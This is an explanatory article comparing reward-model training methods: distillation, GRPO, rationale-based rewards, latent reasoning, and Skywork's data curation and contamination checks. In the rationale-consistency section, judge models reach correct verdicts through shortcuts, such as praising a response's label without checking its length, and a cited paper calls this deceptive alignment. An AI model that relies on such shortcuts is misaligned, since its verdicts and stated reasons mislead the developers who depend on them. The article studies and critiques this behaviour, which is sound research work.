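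To produce the distillation data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 pairs in writing. About a quarter of its assessments were wrong, mostly on the harder chat questions. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 received the question, the failed assessment and the correct verdict, and wrote a new assessment that led to that verdict. Because o3 had the answer before it wrote the reasons, some of those reasons may be justifications after the fact.

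The backbone then learned to reproduce the traces. If $x$ is the prompt with both responses, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of a trace, the loss is

$$L_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_{t} \log r_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $r_\theta$ is the probability that the judge gives to the next token. The model saw each trace once, in batches of 128, so this stage took only about 68 updates. The other 64,000 pairs went into reinforcement learning.

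In that second stage, a prompt tells the judge to start by sorting the question into one of two types. If the question needs mathematics, code, specialist knowledge or several steps of deduction, the judge solves it and then checks both responses against its own solution. For open-ended chat and safety questions, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria and explains why it chose them. It then compares the responses, quoting or paraphrasing them, and gives its verdict as "A" or "B". Chen and colleagues split the task this way because correctness usually matters most in a mathematics question, while a chat response can be good or bad in many ways.

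In one example from the 14B model, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A is a bare list of 11 symptoms, and response B explains seven. A version trained without distillation gave 40% of the weight to relevance, 30% to comprehensiveness and 30% to clarity, and picked A for its longer list. RM-R1 gave 40% to accuracy and picked B, on the grounds that "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" are not typical symptoms. The second reason is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. RM-R1 therefore reached the right verdict partly for a bad reason, and a reward based only on the verdict can't detect that.

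### A group of seven verdicts

The reward is +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Training maximises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,j)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(r_\theta \,\|\, r_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the written judgement with its verdict, $R$ is the reward, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$, set to 0.001, is the weight given to that difference.

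The judge can't tell from a single reward whether it did well, because some pairs are easier than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) solves this by sampling several judgements of the same pair, seven in the case of RM-R1, and scoring each against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_7)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_7)}$$

Suppose five of the seven judgements are right. The rewards are then five +1s and two −1s, with a mean of 3/7, or 0.43, and a standard deviation of 0.90. Each right judgement gets an advantage $A_i$ of (1 − 0.43)/0.90 = 0.63, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 0.43)/0.90 = −1.58. The update makes every token in the right judgements more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to each judgement's advantage.

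If only one judgement had been right, it would have received an advantage of 2.45 and each of the others −0.41, so a rare success gets a large weight. If all seven had been right, or all seven wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair. Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages as +1 and −1, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or rescaling.

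GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\rho_{i,t}$ as the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the judgement was sampled, the objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\right)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $|j_i|$ is the length of the judgement in tokens. If a token in a right judgement had a probability of 10%, the incentive to raise it disappears once it reaches 12%. For a token in a wrong judgement, the incentive to lower it disappears at 8%.

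Every token in a judgement receives the same advantage, so in the sickle-cell example, training would reinforce the doubtful remark about vision loss as much as the sound remarks around it.

### What each part adds at 32B

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their pipeline on RewardBench by adding them to the 32B model one after another:

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
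|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| + rubrics | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| + sorting of questions | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| + distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. It does fall short of the full pipeline, but it supplies 3.7 points of the 5.6-point gain, while each of the other three parts adds 0.6 or 0.7. Given the number of test pairs, the standard error of each average is about 0.6 points. Differences between versions are probably measured somewhat more precisely because all versions judged the same pairs, but the table has only one run per version. The table is good evidence that reinforcement learning helps, but weak evidence about which of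 the smaller additions matters most.

The gains also differ by section. Reinforcement learning raised the Reasoning score by 8.1 points and Chat Hard by 7.2, but lowered Chat by 3.3. Distillation recovered most of the loss in Chat but lowered Reasoning by 1.1 points, contrary to the paper's claim that it improved performance "across all axes".

The measured gain from each part depends on the order in which the parts are added. In the table, the structured prompt and reinforcement learning come first and together add 5.0 points. Distillation comes last, when little room for improvement remains, and adds 0.6. But the team also tested a model with distillation and no reinforcement learning, which scored 89.0% on RewardBench. If distillation is added first, it therefore adds 3.2 points, and reinforcement learning adds the remaining 2.4. The gain from distillation varies from 0.6 to 3.2 points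 presumably because distillation and reinforcement learning partly teach the same thing, which is to work through the responses before choosing.

One way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders, which gives 3.7 points to reinforcement learning and 1.9 to distillation. Whichever method comes first also gets credit for the structured prompt, because the ablation has no row for that prompt without training. The cold-start versions (those without distillation) also used a slightly different reward, with 1 or 0 for the verdict and an extra point for correct formatting. Because GRPO cancels differences of scale, the different reward could have mattered only when some judgements in a group had the right format and others didn't.

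Distillation may also make later reinforcement learning more stable. When Chen and colleagues trained the 14B model without distillation first, its judgements grew steadily longer and the reward fell sharply near the end of training. The reward rose smoothly when reinforcement learning followed distillation.

### How much comes from the labels?

The untrained model in the first row has never seen the training pairs, so its 5.6-point deficit reflects a lack of training both in reasoning about responses and in what the labels favour. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32B model to output only the correct letter. The next table adds results on RM-Bench and RMB. Its first two versions were trained only on the pairs set aside for distillation.

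| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 8,700 pairs | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Distillation, 8,700 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Distillation, then verdicts only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

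(The scores in the first row average 76.8%, not 76.6%.)

On RewardBench, reasoning adds almost nothing. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone reaches 90.9%, half a point below the full pipeline and slightly above the best version with reinforcement learning but no distillation (90.8%). Training on verdicts alone can therefore produce most of the improvement in the earlier ablation, and RewardBench is a poor benchmark for showing what reasoning contributes.

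The other two tests show a clearer benefit. The full pipeline beats fine-tuning on verdicts by 3.7 points on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. Distillation with 8,700 pairs has a higher average score than fine-tuning on verdicts with eight times as many pairs, and almost all of that lead comes from RMB.

Training on verdicts may have damaged an ability the model already had. Fine-tuning the distilled model on verdicts lowered its RMB score from 72.0% to 65.4%, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised it to 73.0%. General chat models often do well on RMB without any training for grading (Qwen2-72B-Instruct scores 72.3%), so reasoning may help mainly by keeping that ability in use. Alternatively, the benchmark may suit judges that use rubrics, since GPT-4 produced RMB's labels after listing the features of a good answer.

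In the paper's closest comparison of the two training methods, the model trained with reinforcement learning scores 81.2% and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning scores 77.8%. Both start from the distilled model, but only the reinforcement learning model writes an assessment before its verdict. The 3.4-point difference therefore reflects both the training method and the reasoning it preserves.

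Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for adding reinforcement learning after distillation. A distillation set contains only good traces. Suppose that a shortcut, such as preferring the longer response, conflicts with the real criterion in 5% of good traces and 20% of bad ones. A distilled model then trains on few cases where the shortcut fails, so it can rely on the shortcut with little penalty. During reinforcement learning, the model also writes bad judgements and loses reward for them. The argument depends on shortcuts failing more often in bad judgements, which seems plausible.

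General reasoning traces can also work. The team trained another 32B judge from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1. They skipped the judging traces, left the rubric instructions out of the prompt, and applied reinforcement learning directly. This judge averaged 81.5%, about the same as the other 32B judge. It scored much higher on RM-Bench's mathematics (91.8% against 80.2%) and code (74.1% against 66.8%), but lower on RMB (69.8% against 73.0%). A model that already reasons well seems not to need training in writing rubrics, at least for questions with a correct answer.

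### A 4B judge of short stories

Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov compared similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and found a much larger gap between them. Their judges compare pairs of short stories that people wrote for the same prompt on Reddit. The original labels come from votes, but the team trained a 32B model, called Gold, on 21,000 of these pairs and used its verdicts to label everything else. Gold agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The accuracy of the smaller judges is their agreement with Gold on 1,000 pairs.

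The 4B judge is a Qwen3 model that already has a mode for reasoning before it answers. It scored as follows after different kinds of training:

| Training of the 4B judge | Agreement with Gold |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR | 60.7% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) trains a model on its own reasoning instead of a stronger teacher's. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict for each training pair, and the developers train it to reproduce the judgements whose verdicts match the labels. They can repeat this with the improved model.

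STaR probably failed because, with only two possible verdicts, bad reasoning often reaches the right one by luck. Suppose a model can tell which story is better in 20% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It is right 60% of the time, so STaR keeps 60 judgements in every 100, and 40 of those are lucky guesses. Two-thirds of the training data would then teach the model to reason as it did when it was guessing. GRPO also rewards lucky guesses, but it penalises unlucky ones on the same pair, so on average it reinforces only reasoning that is right more often than chance.

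GRPO outperformed distillation only after more than 100 training steps. In a separate series of checkpoints, the 4B judge started at 59.7% and reached 64.5% after 100 steps, about the same as distillation. It reached 71.5% after 200 steps and 82.3% after 300. At 16 prompts per step and eight judgements per prompt, 300 steps required 38,400 judgements.

The team also tried to make their judges less sensitive to the order of the stories. They doubled the reward for a right verdict if most of the judge's verdicts were right in both orders. But every right judgement in a group got the same bonus, so the group's rewards only changed from ones and zeros to twos and zeros, which left the advantages the same. If six of the eight judgements are right, for example, the advantage is 0.58 for each right judgement and −1.73 for each wrong one, with or without the bonus. Raychev and colleagues recognised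 that the bonus cancels and don't credit it with any of the improvement.

### Why distillation looks weaker there

Distillation added 4.7 points to this study's 4B judge on RewardBench, similar to the 3.2 points it added to RM-R1's 32B model. The 4.7-point gain looks small only because GRPO added 23.2 points, far more than reinforcement learning added to the 32B model.

The 4B judge had more room to improve because it started out wrong on 40% of pairs, compared with about 14% for the untrained 32B model. Distillation removed roughly an eighth of the 4B judge's errors and a quarter of the 32B model's. Reinforcement learning alone removed 58% of the 4B judge's errors and about a quarter of the 32B model's.

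The teachers also differed in how much they could teach. Claude and o3 are far better than Qwen2.5-32B at checking mathematics and code, and the RM-R1 team corrected their wrong verdicts. Qwen3-32B is larger than its student but from the same family. It apparently had no training in what these readers like, and without that it couldn't teach their preferences, however well it reasoned. GRPO gets information about those preferences directly from the labels. The student could also already reason at length, so imitating another model's reasoning taught it less than it taught Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

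The choice of test probably matters most. Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1 on public benchmarks whose labels came from other people and methods. The 4B judge's test used new pairs of the same kind as its training data, labelled by the same model, Gold, so anything the judge had learned about Gold's peculiarities raised its score. In the same study, judges trained by supervised fine-tuning to output only a verdict also scored much higher than untrained models, although they scored lower than the GRPO judges at every size. Much of the 23-point gain must therefore come from learning Gold's preferences, which doesn't require written reasoning.

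Agreeing with Gold is also not the same as agreeing with readers. If the 4B judge's disagreements with Gold were unrelated to Gold's own errors, the judge would match readers' votes on only about 69% of pairs (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21). Raychev and colleagues didn't report a run that combined distillation with GRPO, and they describe their comparison as evidence for their own recipe, not as an exhaustive test.

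### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning at equal size

A third study, *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses no distillation but compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at two model sizes. It trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the training set from an earlier project, JudgeLM, which contains 100,000 examples of GPT-4 scoring two responses from 1 to 10.

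The reward rule gives more information than a right-or-wrong signal. A judgement earns 2 points if it ranks the two responses in the same order as GPT-4 did, and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. It can also earn up to 1 point for scores close to GPT-4's, 0.2 for a gap between the two scores at least as wide as GPT-4's, and 1 for correct formatting. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 4 and the judge gives 7 and 5, the reward is 2 + 0.6 + 0 + 1 = 3.6. If the judge gives 4 and 8, the reward is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5.

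They tested the judges on held-out JudgeLM items and on PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 human-labeled items. Ties count as a third verdict.

| Judge | JudgeLM (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM (human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B untrained | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| 3B supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 70.6% |
| 3B reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 77.7% |
| 7B untrained | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| 7B supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.6% |
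| 7B reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 78.3% |

On GPT-4's labels, reinforcement learning leads by only 0.1 points at 3B and 1.7 at 7B. On human labels, which neither model had trained on, it leads by 7.1 points at 3B and 4.7 at 7B. The pattern is similar for RM-R1, which verdict training almost matched on RewardBench but trailed on the other tests. Fitting the labels directly seems to work well on familiar material, but judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning seem to lose less performance when the material or the labellers change.

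This comparison also changes more than the training method. In the paper's example, the fine-tuned 7B judge gives its scores ("5,5") before a short explanation, so the explanation can't influence them, whereas JudgeLRM reasons before scoring. A fine-tuned judge that reasoned first might have closed some of the gap.

Chen, Hu and colleagues believe the advantage comes from reasoning, because it was largest on topics that required more reasoning. They divided PandaLM into five topic areas and had a language model rate how much reasoning each item needed. In entertainment and media, where 29% of items needed reasoning, the 7B judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 4.5 F1 points higher than the fine-tuned one (F1 balances missed and false verdicts). In office productivity, where only 7% needed it, the two judges were level.

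The correlation across the five areas is very strong, but it rests on only five points, and the ratings look unreliable. One printed example asks for a solution to $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two responses are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. According to the rating model's explanation, the item needs little reasoning because $x = 2$ is easy to confirm as correct. But substituting 2 gives −20, and the only real solution is 4. The human annotators had called the item a tie, presumably because both answers are wrong.

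The extra rewards for well-chosen scores seem to help. Without them, the 7B judge's agreement with people on PandaLM fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. A bonus for longer reasoning did not change the agreement.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a judge will perform well on other benchmarks. In RM-R1's tests, JudgeLRM scored 75.2% on RewardBench and 53.1% on RMB, while RM-R1's own 7B judge scored 85.2% and 66.4%. The two projects used different training data, prompts, rewards and training stages, so the gap can't be attributed to distillation alone.

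### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

A reward based only on the verdict reinforces good and bad reasons equally when they lead to the same verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often judges give the same reasons as people. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explain their preferences, with each explanation broken into separate points by GPT-5. The judge also lists its reasons, and another language model matches the two lists one to one. The judge's *rationale consistency* is the share of human points that it recovers.

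In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred response B because response A never names the product, uses hashtags, and exceeds the limit, though they noted that B leaves out part of the message. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3's reasons covered three of these four points and o3-mini's covered none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" label, without checking the length.

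Wang, Liu and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, a term that in AI safety usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Their evidence shows a judge that uses shortcuts, and none of it suggests such pretence. A low score also doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are false, since a judge can cite a real fault that the annotator didn't mention.

To train judges with better reasons, they multiplied two rewards:

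$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}(k)$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a judge with the wrong verdict gets no reward. $|R_h|$ is the number of points the human annotator made, $\mathbb{1}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the judge's first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the annotator made four points, and the first and third of the judge's three reasons match. The rationale reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. It would have been 0.50 if the matching reasons had come first and second, so the judge scores higher when it lists matching reasons first.

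They trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with GRPO, once with this reward and once with the verdict reward alone, and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. One model has 14 billion parameters, and the other, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
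| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains are 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and 6 to 9 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is a small test, but an improvement at both model sizes and on both tests is unlikely to be due to chance. This is also the cleanest comparison here, because both judges reason before their verdicts and only the reward differs.

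During training, the verdict reward and the combined reward produced almost identical accuracy on verdicts, but the reasons given for those verdicts differed. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 started at 25.1%, then fell to 21.1% under the verdict reward and rose to 37.2% under the combined one. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict reward and fell to almost zero under the combined one. Checking evidence takes effort, and the verdict reward gives no extra credit for it when a vaguer reason leads to the same verdict.

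On a separate set of creative-writing pairs, the combined reward improved rationale consistency much less, from 23.9% to 25.3%, while the verdict reward lowered it to 16.8%. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge wrote reasons that matched the annotators' but gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

Better reasoning may not be the only cause of the higher accuracy. When all judgements in a group reach the right verdict, the verdict reward gives each an advantage of zero. The combined reward still favours those with better reasons, so the model keeps learning from easy pairs. The combined reward also uses the annotators' explanations, which the other judge never received, so it is partly an improvement in data. That data is expensive because Wang, Liu and colleagues don't think current models can yet replace people in supplying the explanations.

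### Reasoning that feeds a score

A reasoning judge that grades in words lacks the fine scale of a scalar reward model. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a system called LatentRM. One 4B model reads the prompt and the responses and writes an assessment with criteria. A second 4B model, which starts as a copy of the first, reads the prompt, responses and assessment and outputs a number for each response.

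The scalar model learns from the labels in the usual way. The writing model gets its reward from the scalar model, and the two train together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\left[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

where $z$ is the written assessment, $y$ is the correct ranking, $p_\theta$ is the writing model, and $p_\varphi$ is the probability that the scalar model gives to that ranking. An assessment earns more reward the more it helps the scalar model to favour the right response.

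Suppose the writing model produces two assessments of the same pair. Given the first, the scalar model assigns the correct ranking a probability of 90%, and given the second, 60%. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.11 and −0.51, and subtracting their average gives advantages of +0.20 and −0.20. Under RM-R1's rule, both assessments would get +1 because both lead to the right choice. Like the reward for reasons, this reward can differ between two correct judgements, but it doesn't need human explanations.

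Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with simpler judges built from the same Qwen3-4B model. All of them trained on the same 43,000 prompts, some with more than two responses. Each judge was scored by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means 80% accuracy.

| Judge | General | Mathematics | Science and code | Safety | Planted flaws | All |
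|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written scores, untrained | 0.592 | 0.398 | 0.506 | 0.496 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Written scores, reinforcement learning | 0.586 | 0.541 | 0.470 | 0.758 | 0.702 | 0.588 |
| Scalar | 0.649 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.929 | 0.807 | 0.673 |
| Reasoning and scalar, separate goals | 0.655 | 0.677 | 0.706 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.706 |
| LatentRM | 0.662 | 0.685 | 0.712 | 0.850 | 0.887 | 0.712 |

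Reinforcement learning improved the judge with written scores by 0.091 overall, or about 4.5 points of accuracy, but slightly worsened its results on general chat and on science and code. The ordinary scalar model beat this judge in every column. The test items come from the same datasets as the training data, and direct training on labels also did well under that condition in the other studies.

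Adding reasoning to the scalar model raised τ from 0.673 to 0.706, a gain of between 1 and 2 points of accuracy. That version has the same two parts as LatentRM, but its writing model learns from a separate reward for its written scores. LatentRM ties the writing model's reward to the scalar model instead, which raised τ by only another 0.006. Lee and colleagues report that LatentRM also leads on outside benchmarks. It has an advantage over the plain scalar model because it has twice as many parameters and uses much more computation per verdict. Even so, it does worse on safety, ranking about 92.5% of pairs correctly compared with the scalar model's 96.5%.

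## How much does better preference data add?

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI improved the labels and kept the learning method fixed, whereas the methods in the previous section change how a judge learns from its labels. Their earlier reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on about 77,000 pairs, averages 69.1% over seven tests. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model with the same backbone, trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million curated pairs, averages 85.8%. The gain is almost 17 points, more than three times what a tenfold increase in model size adds.

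Skywork had some reason to keep the loss function unchanged. Several teams had built reward models from Google's Gemma-2-27B with modified losses, and all of them had lower average scores than Skywork's version with the unmodified loss.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

The data started as 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the pairs, a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both. The data was then curated in two stages.

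Stage 1 covered up to about a million pairs and repeated one cycle eight times. Language models first described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a user would want, and a guideline for choosing. Human annotators then labelled some of the pairs using this description. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chat models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. These human-labelled pairs are the *gold* pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for roughly nine months, or about 100,000 in total, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each.

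The gold pairs served as a test and as examples, while the reward model trained on *silver* pairs, which language models had labelled. After each round of training, the team ran the reward model on the gold pairs. Let $p$ be the probability that it gives to the human choice. The pipeline then searched the unverified pool for the $k$ pairs with the most similar prompts and descriptions, where

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

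and the brackets mean rounding up. If the model gives the human choice a probability of 80%, then 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, and the search returns two new pairs. If the model prefers the wrong response, the search returns eight. Most of the new material therefore resembles questions that the model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Several language models labelled the new pairs. Their prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs with their human verdicts, and the pipeline randomised the order of the two responses. It combined each model's repeated votes, then combined the results across models. The pipeline added the new labels to the silver set and began the next cycle.

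Stage 2 processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. The best reward model from Stage 1 checked each original label, and where they disagreed, the language models judged the pair, again with gold examples in the prompt. A second reward model, the gold model, was trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair stayed in the data only if the gold model and either the language models or the best reward model agreed with the original label. This left 26 million pairs. In an experimental version, the team also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added them back, which raised the average score from 85.8% to 88.6%.

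### How bad were the original labels?

The team tested the filter by asking people to review samples of its decisions. The reviewers agreed with the original label on 86% of the pairs the filter had kept, and with the reversed label on 92% of those it had flipped. If these rates held for all 26 million kept and 14 million discarded pairs, people would reject about 41% of the original labels (0.14 × 26 + 0.92 × 14 = 16.5 million of 40 million). Some of that is ordinary disagreement about taste, but the original labels are still very noisy.

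More of this data did not help. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not produce a reward model better than the initial seed model. Of the reward models trained on each of 39 public datasets separately, the best averaged 69.4%. A model trained on all 39 together averaged 68.9%.

Random mistakes can't easily explain this. If labels are wrong at random at a rate $\eta$, a learner needs roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many to learn the same thing. At a 41% error rate, that is about 31 times as many, so 12 million noisy pairs should still be worth almost 400,000 clean ones. The errors are more likely to be systematic. If the models that labelled these datasets favoured long answers, for example, more data would only strengthen the preference for length.

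Uncurated data can work when it comes from a better source. *WorldPM*'s forum votes improved most reward models without relabelling, but those votes came from people, whereas the Skywork pool is mostly synthetic.

### What the annotators contributed

The next table shows how the average score changes during Stage 1, again on the early version of the dataset. The last row gives the score after the rejected pairs are added back with their labels reversed.

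| Data | Seed | Cycle 1 | Cycle 5 | Cycle 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0% | 70.5% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0% | 74.0% | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0% | 77.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

The first and last rows give the best estimate of how much correct labels improve accuracy, because they use mostly the same pairs. After eight cycles they differ by 10.8 points, with the same model size and objective. Reversing labels added 4 points when people had guided the filter and almost nothing when they hadn't (74.2% to 74.5%). Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, and without human guidance the filter apparently couldn't identify the wrong labels.

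That filter probably also had some human help, because it used the best reward model from each cycle, and those models seem to have come from the guided pipeline. A version with no human input might do worse.

Liu and colleagues tested the components separately within the first cycle. Filtering by language models alone raised the seed model's score by 0.1 points, a gain they concede may be due to chance. Showing those models similar gold examples added a further 0.9 points. Human curation added 2.3 points.

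The instructions and tools mattered more than having a person make the choice. The team gave the same annotators three comparable batches of pairs and varied what they could use:

| Annotation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seed model, no new labels | 71.0% |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4% |
| + description of the pair | 72.1% |
| + search engine, chat models and full protocol | 74.2% |

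Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotation could be chance, but the full protocol's 3.2-point gain is too large for that. In a related check, people without language-model tools matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while language models that saw similar gold examples matched them on 93% and 84%. Annotators produced the gold labels with help from chat models, so the labels are not a neutral standard here, but unaided people do miss errors in code and facts that a tool would catch.

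"Human curation" in this pipeline therefore includes a good deal of machine judgement. The labelling models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and later Gemini 2.5 Pro and other systems with web search, all far larger than 8 billion parameters. A single judge that combined the labelling models' votes averaged 86.0% on the seven tests, about the same as the 8B reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. Some of the apparent benefit of data is knowledge transferred from larger models through their labels.

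In the most quoted ablation, an 8B model trained on only 1.8% of the 16-million-pair mixture, about 290,000 pairs, outperformed INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model. This suggests that most of the 26 million pairs contribute little individually. It doesn't show that 1.8% of the effort is enough, because those pairs had been through a filter that depended on months of annotation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the two models come from different teams and were trained on different data.

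### Overlap with the tests

High scores would mean less if the training data contained the test questions. Public preference data carries this risk because many datasets and benchmarks reuse the same prompts. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) lists contamination as a concern for its own benchmark as well as for RewardBench and RM-Bench, because all three contain AI-generated material.

The usual defence is to search for matching runs of words, called n-grams. The Skywork team removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the first prompt of any test item. This filter misses short prompts. One RM-Bench prompt, a request for an executive summary of a company's website, is only seven words long, so it contains no run of 13. The team later repeated the search with runs as short as five words, included the responses, and had a large Qwen3 model review the matches. The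 review found only common phrases and no real overlap.

Even a thorough search for shared wording can miss near-copies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that had apparently trained on benchmark problems with only the numbers changed, and notes that contamination is hard to prove when developers don't release their data.

According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the RewardBench team warned that about 5,000 prompts in Skywork's first dataset might overlap with the benchmark. The developers removed the suspect pairs and retrained, and RewardBench scores rose slightly, so the overlap had not inflated them. But the cleaned set still contained 445 contaminated prompts by the paper's count, which was based on matches longer than seven words. That set became the seed for V2. The later 13-word filter may have removed some of these prompts, and the rest were presumably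 dismissed as harmless in the second search.

RewardBench 2 provides an independent check, because most of the prompts that Malik and colleagues used were new. Skywork's 8B model rose from 71.8% to 84.1% on it between the two generations. On RM-Bench, which uses older public material, it rose from 64.7% to 92.8%. The smaller gain on new prompts is consistent with some contamination, but the tests also differ in format and difficulty. Memorised answers cannot easily explain a 12-point gain on mostly unseen questions.

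Every ablation above comes from the Skywork team's own training runs, so it is unclear whether other groups would get the same gains. Outsiders can check the released models' benchmark scores, but to confirm that curation caused those scores, another group would have to retrain with and without the curated labels, ideally more than once. Repeated runs matter because a small change in the training data can shift scores substantially. In the first-generation models, removing about 4% of the training pairs lowered the Llama version's RM-Bench score from 71.8% to 64.7%, although its RewardBench score rose.

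### The same data on different backbones

The curated data does not help every backbone equally. These models all trained on the curated Skywork mixture:

| Backbone | RM-Bench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.1% | 82.8% |

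Llama-3.1-8B beats Qwen3-8B by 10.2 points on RM-Bench. The gap is widest on the hard comparisons, which test for style bias (86.5% for Llama against 70.1% for Qwen). Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap. The 3B Llama and the 4B Qwen are almost level, so it isn't a general advantage of the Llama family.

One possible explanation is the later training that Qwen3 models receive before release. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen developers have said publicly that this training makes the models hard to fine-tune further. Nvidia's trouble with Qwen3-14B, which scored below its Qwen2.5 predecessor on RewardBench, fits this explanation. But the older Qwen2.5-7B does even worse than Qwen3-8B on the Skywork data, so the later training can't fully explain the results.

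The pipeline may also have suited Llama. The team tested its mixture on Llama-3.1-8B. If it used the same backbone for the reward models inside the pipeline, the search for difficult pairs would have collected pairs that were difficult for Llama, and Llama's judgements would have shaped the filter. Running the first few cycles with a Qwen reward model would test this.

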